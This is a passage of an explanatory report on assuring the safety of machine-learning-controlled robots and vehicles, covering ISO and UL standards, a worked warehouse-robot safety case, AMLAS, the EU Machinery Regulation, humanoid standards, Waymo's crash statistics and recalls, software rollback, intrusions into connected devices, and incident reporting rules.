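A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, begins to fill the gap. It sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can assure with existing functional safety standards, those that need extra methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot be certified against it.

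### Robots in factories and among the public

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm that is fairly harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous with a blade. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the layout and any fence. Its 2025 edition also includes the limits on contact between people and robots that were previously published separately in ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025, so older arms can stay in service under earlier rules.

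A factory can comply with safety standards while a learned model chooses a robot arm's movements, as long as conventional safety functions limit the arm's speed and force and stop it when necessary. These functions work the same way whatever the model commands. They give no protection when the danger comes from which object the robot chooses, as with the robot that pours cleaning product into a drinking glass.

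ISO 13482 covers robots that work close to the public. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, such as household servants, wearable walking aids and machines that carry people. It requires that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk, and the maker can either make the decisions more reliable or limit their effects. But it does not explain how to measure the reliability of a learned model. Limiting the effects is often easier to demonstrate. For example, a maker could let a drinks robot take bottles only from one marked shelf, which is much simpler than proving that its model recognises every poison.

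A new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots and adds material on functional safety. According to Le Fil Robotique's trade guide *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), it was a final draft in June 2026 and still unpublished as of the guide's September review.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause harm while working as designed. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for triggering conditions like this one, redesign the system to handle the ones they find, and keep testing to find others. The standard was written for road vehicles, but robot engineers can use the same approach. It fits learned components well because most of their errors don't involve a broken part.

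Nobody can count the conditions that testing has not found. If a team discovers 20 in its first 500 hours of testing and two in the next 500, there may be few left to find, or the test site may have run out of variety. In the second case, another 500 hours there would seem reassuring but would not show how many remain.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires makers of autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver, to write a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, and calls for an independent assessment. But it sets no numerical limit on risk, so a maker could satisfy it with a careful argument that its product meets an undemanding target.

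### A safety case for a warehouse robot

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 50 wheeled robots carry crates along aisles where people take goods from shelves. Each robot stops if its laser scanner, mounted near the floor, detects legs in the way. The scanner cannot detect a worker who leans out from a step inside a shelf bay, because only the worker's head and arms are in the aisle. A camera with a learned detector is used to detect workers in this position.

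| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The robots are acceptably safe for carrying crates here, with at most one serious collision with a person in 10 million robot hours | The four sub-claims below |
| Operating conditions | Dry, level floor; lights on; trained adults only; loads up to 100 kilograms; one named software version | Site survey and contract |
| Sub-claim 1 | The team has identified the important hazards | STPA, visits to every shift, accident reports from similar sites |
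| Sub-claim 2 | A robot stops for anyone whose legs are in its path | Certificates for the scanner and brakes; stopping tests with full loads and worn wheels |
| Sub-claim 3 | The camera misses at most one in 1,000 people who lean into the aisle | 2,995 staged trials without a miss |
| Sub-claim 4 | The operating conditions stay as described | Monthly checks; robots that will not start with the wrong software |

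The fleet runs for 200,000 robot hours a year, so the top claim allows one serious collision in 50 years. Suppose workers lean into the path of an approaching robot ten times a year, or once in 20,000 robot hours. If the camera misses one in 1,000 of them and every miss causes a serious collision, the result is

1/20,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20 million robot hours

which uses half of the permitted risk and leaves the other half for everything else. The 2,995 clean trials give 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 1,000, by the same calculation as in the audit of a video feed (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

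Now an engineer notices that everybody in the trials wore an orange vest. In December the loading doors stay open, and temporary workers put dark coats on over their vests. If a fifth of the people who lean into the aisle wear dark coats, and the camera misses one in 20 of those, its overall miss rate is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108

or about one in 93. The fleet would then have a serious collision roughly every nine years, and the top claim would be false, even though all 2,995 test results are genuine. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

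The warehouse could repeat the trials with dark coats or require workers to wear vests over their coats, though a vest rule works only while supervisors enforce it. A stronger remedy is a second safety scanner, mounted at chest height and certified for dark clothing, so that the safety case no longer depends on the camera.

A safety case also applies only to the system it describes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned controllers, ties every claim to a particular machine, task, environment and body of evidence, and warns against assuming that the evidence still holds after a material change. The trials above provide little evidence about robots with a new camera, or about the same robots in a warehouse with wider shelves. The case also needs a rule for where a robot may stop, because a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new hazard.

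### Where AMLAS fits

Sub-claim 3 needs more support than a test score, because the result depends on how the team chose its data and trained the model. Researchers at the University of York published a method for this part of the case in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, and each produces both evidence and a written argument. For the warehouse camera they might run as follows:

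1. **Scope.** The team takes a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole robot (do not hit a person who leans into the aisle) and decides what the camera must contribute.
2. **Requirements.** It turns this into something measurable, such as detecting 999 in 1,000 leaning people from 5 metres away, in every posture, light level and type of clothing on a list.
3. **Data.** It specifies what images it needs and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
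4. **Learning.** It trains the model, records its choices and tests on data set aside for development.
5. **Verification.** It tests the finished model on data that the developers have never had.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model and checks that it still works with the robot's own cameras and computer.

The last stage matters because a good model can fail on different equipment. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert panel at an automotive engineering congress, gives the example of a model trained on high-definition simulated images that fails when the real camera's resolution is only 800 by 600.

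AMLAS would have exposed the problem with dark coats at the second or third stage if someone had put coats on the list. Otherwise, the team could have completed all six stages without finding it. The method therefore depends on the hazard analysis for the whole robot, which also provides the acceptable miss rate.

It also assumes that the team can inspect and control the training data. That is realistic for a person detector but much less so for a robot built on another company's general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may change such models without the system owner's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

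### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write safety cases begin with the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She argues that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have caught. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In the warehouse, a team with 2,995 clean trials and a delivery date would have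 a similar reason not to check for problems involving dark coats.

The usual response is independent review. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case for completeness and genuine evidence, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that others can trace changes. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer needs time, access to the machine and the power to reject the case. It would also help to pay the reviewer to try to disprove the claims, for instance by spending a week in the warehouse looking for people the camera misses.

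Authors can also record the evidence against their own case, including failed tests and unresolved doubts. Readers need this record to judge the rest of the evidence, because a passed test is weaker evidence if it followed several failures. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the warehouse test on a single attempt, but if the team may start again after each failure, its chance of passing within five attempts is more than 20 percent.

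A third reply is to update the case after incidents. The warehouse case predicts that a robot will hit a leaning worker once in 100 years, which makes the chance of a collision in the first year about 1 percent. If one happens that year, the managers should suspect a false assumption rather than bad luck, and suspend the claim until they know which it was. If staff report near misses, the managers can make the same correction before anyone is hurt.

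None of these replies removes the author's bias, and the Nimrod shows that they can fail together. But a written case gives critics specific claims to challenge. The engineer who noticed the vests could work out which claim they undermined and by how much, which would have been difficult with only a certificate from the maker. The best way to meet Leveson's objection is to use STPA to search for ways the robot could do harm and the safety case to show what the team did about each.

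### What the EU Machinery Regulation changes

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. The recent delays to parts of the EU AI Act do not postpone it, as Le Fil Robotique points out. Under the directive, a robot maker could usually assess its own product. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that contain such systems, even if the maker follows a published standard.

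The requirement for outside assessment depends on whether the learned component performs a safety function. If a model in the warehouse robot only plans routes, and a conventional scanner stops the robot for people, the model performs no safety function and the maker can still do its own assessment. If a camera system uses a learned model to protect leaning workers, it performs a safety function, and the outside body would examine that system, though not necessarily the rest of the robot.

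The term "self-evolving" is open to dispute. It clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the warehouse, but many makers train a model once and then freeze it, and on a narrow reading the rule doesn't cover frozen models. That reading would exclude many of the systems for which an outside check is most useful, since a frozen model can miss a person in a dark coat just as easily as one that keeps learning. A cautious maker would plan for the assessment even if its model is frozen.

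Several other duties apply to machines that learn or act with some autonomy:

- The maker's risk assessment must cover behaviour that the machine may develop after sale.
- Learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker or user must keep the data for a year.

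The rules give makers a reason to keep safety functions simple and conventional, which is usually good engineering. Makers of two-legged robots may not be able to do this. If a learned controller keeps the robot upright, and a fall could injure someone, the controller is arguably a safety function, and no separate brake can replace it.

### Humanoid standards at the end of 2026

The most relevant international project is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to machines, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots steered entirely by remote control and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A second part will cover installing these robots in a workplace. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists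 a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the first part as a European standard.

China is setting standards faster, though so far mostly for capability. A standards framework released in February has six parts, one of them on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The country's first six national standards for humanoids followed in October. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects, and none is specifically about safety. The industry ministry published five more standards in November, according to the finance portal CNFOL's *Ministry Publishes Five Humanoid Robot Standards* (2026).

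Mandatory safety rules are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December the ministry's *Notice Seeking Comments on Nine Mandatory National Standards Projects* (2026) asked for comments on plans to develop or revise nine compulsory standards. *China to Draft Ethical Design Requirements for Humanoid Robots* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the nine include standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design for humanoids.

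| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026; unpublished in September, with no date announced | Balancing robots in workplaces |
| Six Chinese national standards | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 | General rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation, simulation testing |
| Five Chinese ministry standards | Published 16 November 2026 | Capability evaluation, key parts, training |
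| Nine compulsory Chinese standards | Proposed; comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 | Includes electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design |
| Chinese draft plan | Comments closed on 23 September 2026 | At least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 |

The ethical design standard would cover more than injuries. Zhou and Zhang report that it would require robots to keep reminding users that they are machines, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry call for people to be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A two-legged robot would need a gentler way to stop than cutting the power, which could make it fall.

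Humanoid robots may well be deployed before the standards for them are ready. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government initiative, launched in June, that aims for the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. In Europe, Le Fil Robotique warns buyers that no harmonised standard yet fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid. Products that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the EU law it covers. Without one, a maker that wants to sell a walking humanoid in 2027 will have to argue directly from the law's requirements, and a good safety case would help with that.

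### Extending the old standards or starting again

Li and colleagues report that their panel's safety engineers wanted to adapt proven methods rather than discard them. In this view, hazard analysis, traceable requirements and several layers of protection remain useful but must account for dependence on data, uncertain outputs and performance that drifts over time. The standards bodies are largely taking this approach. ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* covers requirements common to industrial and service robots, and the new ISO 13482 revises an existing text.

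Lee and colleagues argue for a new discipline because a traditional safety case relies on a fixed specification, known failure modes and a design that stays the same after approval. Developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, and often have no agreed right answer to test against. They may then argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, but this is weak support if nobody showed that the old one was safe. The National Academies committee also called for a new engineering discipline, though one that draws on both existing fields.

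The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and they accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. The two sides still disagree about how much of the proof of safety can rest on conventional parts. In the warehouse, nearly all of it can, because a scanner and a brake keep people safe whatever the learned model does. Existing standards need only modest additions there.

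Engineers need much more than conventional safeguards where safety depends on the learned model itself, as when a controller keeps a humanoid on its feet or a household robot has to recognise bleach. A safety integrity level (SIL) for the motors does not help with either problem. Engineers need accepted methods for deciding how many homes to test in, how much weight to give simulation results, and when a changed model requires new trials. Few researchers seem to be working on standards, which the humanoid studies reviewed by Sárosi covered less often than physical safety. Until such methods exist, it is prudent to limit these robots to places and tasks where a conventional safeguard is enough, for example by keeping a humanoid in an area that people cannot enter while it is standing.

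## Test evidence, software updates and incident reports compared

How much a clean test record proves depends mainly on its length. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For 30 trials or more, it is close to

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule explains why the audit of a video feed needed 299 clean accounts to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and why the warehouse camera needed 2,995 clean trials to show a rate below one in 1,000.

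### What a clean record proves in each setting

If a detector catches every gun in 30 staged trials at a school, the school has shown only that the detector misses no more than about 10 percent of guns (3/30). To show a miss rate below 1 percent, it would need 300 detections in a row. The trials must also be independent. If one actor carries the same replica down the same corridor 30 times, the result provides very little evidence about other guns and other corridors.

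A robot maker that wants to show fewer than one serious injury per million robot hours needs 3 million hours without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots running non-stop would reach that total in 125 days, and a single robot would take 342 years. If one injury occurred in that time, the maker would need about 4.7 million hours in total, with no second injury, to support the same claim, although the one injury would not prove the robots unsafe.

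The rule of three doesn't work for most harms from a feed, because people also become depressed without using it. The company has to compare two groups instead. For a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. If the harm normally affects one user in 10,000 and the feed raises it by 10 percent, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00011, so each group needs about 16 million users. Only the largest services could run such a test. Detecting a 1 percent rise would take about 1.6 billion users per group.

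### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have the largest public safety record of any machine controlled by machine learning. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes a running comparison of its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

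The second figure is based on very few crashes. The published numbers imply about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Under the statistical method Waymo uses for its crash rates, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is between 85 and 99 percent, which is large even at the low end.

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, where they drove 96.8 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.031 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate in those cities. But Atlanta contributed only 8.6 million miles, which gives a bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22 there. Atlanta's record is therefore too short to show that the cars are safer there. Grouping three cities because they had no serious crashes also biases the result in Waymo's favor, so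 the figure for all five areas is the better one.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. These are the main types in which somebody was hurt:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
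| With no other road user | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from every American operator of self-driving cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, a self-driving car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it (95 percent confidence interval: about one in 20 to one in four). For human drivers, the two counts are equal. Jang found no sign in the data that abrupt braking made self-driving cars more likely to be hit.

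The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If chance variation in the 64 crashes were the only uncertainty, the true reduction would be between about 60 and 76 percent. Estimates for individual cities ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

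### Disputes over the human benchmark

Human drivers do not report about half of their crashes, including a third of those that injure someone, while robotaxi companies have to report even fairly minor ones. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this but leaves the rate of serious injuries unadjusted, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS instead examined 736 crashes that the companies had reported and removed those an ordinary driver would not have reported, which left 22 percent.

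The choice of roads also affects the comparison. The engineer Henry Liu objects in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This would be a good objection to a comparison with all American driving, but Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The results therefore hold for city streets in places with little snow, and they do not show how the cars perform elsewhere.

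Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that this alone should reduce harm to occupants. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more severe self-driving crashes and 66 percent of comparable human ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of that gap. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82 percent.

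The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver probably prevents fewer crashes than the headline figure suggests. Waymo says there is no public mileage data for taxi drivers or for sober drivers alone. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. In that study, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models.

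Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes for a reliable comparison with human drivers. In their first 127 million miles, they were in two, and were not directly responsible for either. One researcher whom Zipper quotes divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this compares different things, because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. Counted in the same way as Waymo's cars, human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which puts Waymo slightly ahead. But two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs to drive a billion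 miles before anyone can judge how its fatal crash rate compares.

None of this evidence applies to other companies. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, a free self-driving program, in simulation and on a closed track. It passed the tests for only six of 14 driving skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A short test before public release can rule out a bad system, because its failures show up quickly, but it can't prove that a good system is safe.

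### What an update does to earlier evidence

The rule of three is valid only if the failure rate stays the same from trial to trial, and a software update can change that rate. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update. Each new version would then need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than a human driver (3 divided by the human rate of 0.21 per million miles). Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could do this within weeks, but a small company might release its next version before reaching that total.

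A full reset of the test evidence is too strict for many updates. New software does not change the brakes, so the earlier brake tests still count. Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and focus new tests on those where the two behave differently. This comparison works less well for unrecorded situations, because retraining a neural network can change its response to almost anything.

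Waymo's school bus recall shows that a long safety record may be poor evidence about a new software version. The company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to GovTech. That autumn they began driving past stopped school buses, at least 19 times according to Texas officials, and once while a student was still in the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, limits the fault to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The dates suggest that an update introduced it, though Waymo would not discuss this with Zipper. Passing a stopped bus isn't a crash, so the fault could have continued for months without affecting the crash rate. Waymo had corrected all 3,067 cars by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator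 Says* (2025).

### Release and rollback

The three settings differ in how quickly a company can withdraw a bad update and in what it can fall back on.

| | Feed | Camera network | Robot fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the update goes | The company's servers | The vendor's servers, or a computer at each site | Every robot |
| First stage of release | A random 1 percent of users | A few sites, which may not resemble the rest | A few robots under supervision |
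| Time to withdraw it | Minutes to about a day | Similar on central servers, longer site by site | Until each robot is parked and connected |
| What withdrawal cannot undo | Illness, and the accounts users have begun to follow | A missed weapon, or a wrongful arrest | An injury |
| Temporary fallback | The previous ranking | The previous version, with more checks by staff | Standing still, or easier conditions |

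A staged release finds only frequent faults in robots, as it does in feeds. If a maker tries an update on ten robots for a week, the robots run for at most 1,680 hours in total. Even if they injure no one in that time, the true injury rate could still be one per 560 hours. Simulation and tests with staged hazards therefore have to supply most of the evidence before the release.

On a camera network, an update can also change how often detections cross the alarm threshold. If the new model gives every object a higher score, a threshold that produced one false alarm a day might produce ten. The vendor should repeat the staged tests and reset the threshold at each site, and do the same after a rollback if the lighting or cameras have changed in the meantime.

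Robots in a fleet may also run different software versions, since some may update before others. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a robot can still carry out a chain of actions safely after one part of its software changes, and measuring how often an upgrade forces a rollback. The paper does not measure how safe existing fleets are.

Going back to an older software version doesn't help if it has the same fault. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing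 new software on 16 June and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with systems dating back to March 2022, so an older version may have had the same fault. Keeping the cars off freeways removed the hazard within a day, four weeks before the new software was ready. Waymo also changed how its cars operated as an interim remedy in a recall over flooded roads.

### Intruders in connected cameras and robots

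The statistics above are calculated as if failures were independent accidents. But someone who breaks into a company's network can make thousands of devices fail together at a time of their choosing.

In March 2021 an intruder gained administrator access to the systems of Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected security cameras. The FTC later said the intruder could watch more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and schools. The cameras were working normally, so testing their accuracy would not have revealed the danger. An intruder with this kind of access might also be able to turn cameras off before an attack.

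In May 2024 intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes. That October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the intruders had shouted racist insults through the loudspeakers and used one machine to chase a family's dog. A vacuum cleaner is too light and slow to do much damage, but the same access to a robot with a strong arm could injure someone.

Software updates can spread attacks as well as repairs. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised model updates among the ways to corrupt a robot's model of the world. Devices can protect themselves by accepting only updates with the maker's digital signature, but this fails if an intruder steals the signing key. A robot also needs an emergency stop and limits on speed and force that no remote command can change. Rolling back an update can create a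 security risk, because the older version may contain a hole that the update closed. Makers can avoid this by keeping security repairs separate from the learned model, so that they can roll back the model without removing the repairs.

### Who has to report what

The rules for reporting incidents are strictest where harm is easiest to see.

| Setting | What must be reported | To whom | What the public can see |
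|---|---|---|---|
| US robotaxis | Crashes above a set threshold, and safety defects | The road safety regulator, NHTSA | Crash files and recall reports, but not every company's mileage |
| Robots in US workplaces | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye | The workplace safety regulator, OSHA | Records of severe injuries, with little about software |
| Gun detectors in US schools | No national duty to report false alarms or missed guns | Nobody in particular | Lawsuits, news reports and an occasional official inquiry |
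| High-risk security systems in the EU | Serious incidents, once the delayed rules apply | National authorities | No routine list of incidents |
| Large feeds in the EU | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, but not individual illnesses | The European Commission | The company's published assessment and audit |

Under the robotaxi rules, the regulator can learn of a crash quickly. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* records that when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. Hazards that do not cause a crash can take longer to reach the regulator. Waymo's own monitoring found a car passing a school bus on 22 September 2025, but media reports prompted the official investigation, which began on 17 October (NHTSA, *Investigation PE25013*, 2025). Recall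 notices can also come late. In May 2025 Waymo filed one for software that predated a version it had released six months earlier (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

Crash counts mean little without the distance driven, which companies do not have to disclose. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wants the regulator to require every company to report mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting rules, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

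The right denominator is even harder to find for databases that collect AI incidents of every kind. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the self-driving incidents in one such database by the miles that companies had driven in California, and got 1.67 per million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human crash rate, though the two look close, because the database includes near misses and some of the incidents happened outside California. For a gun detector, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of objects it examined, which schools seldom publish.

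Companies also write the reports themselves. Jang looked at 512 crashes for which the company had named a police force on the form. In at least 237, the written description did not mention the police. The form and the description together gave a fairly complete account, but a researcher who read only the description would have underestimated many of the crashes.

Some harms go unreported because a report requires someone to notice the harm and connect it to the system. A worker whose hand is crushed by a robot can do both, but nobody can when a security device misses a gun, and usually nobody can when a feed makes someone's depression worse.

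The rule of three works only if somebody would notice every failure. If people report just one failure in ten, n trials without a report put the upper bound on the failure rate at 30/n instead of 3/n. If nobody can trace the harm, an absence of reports gives no upper bound, however many people use the service.
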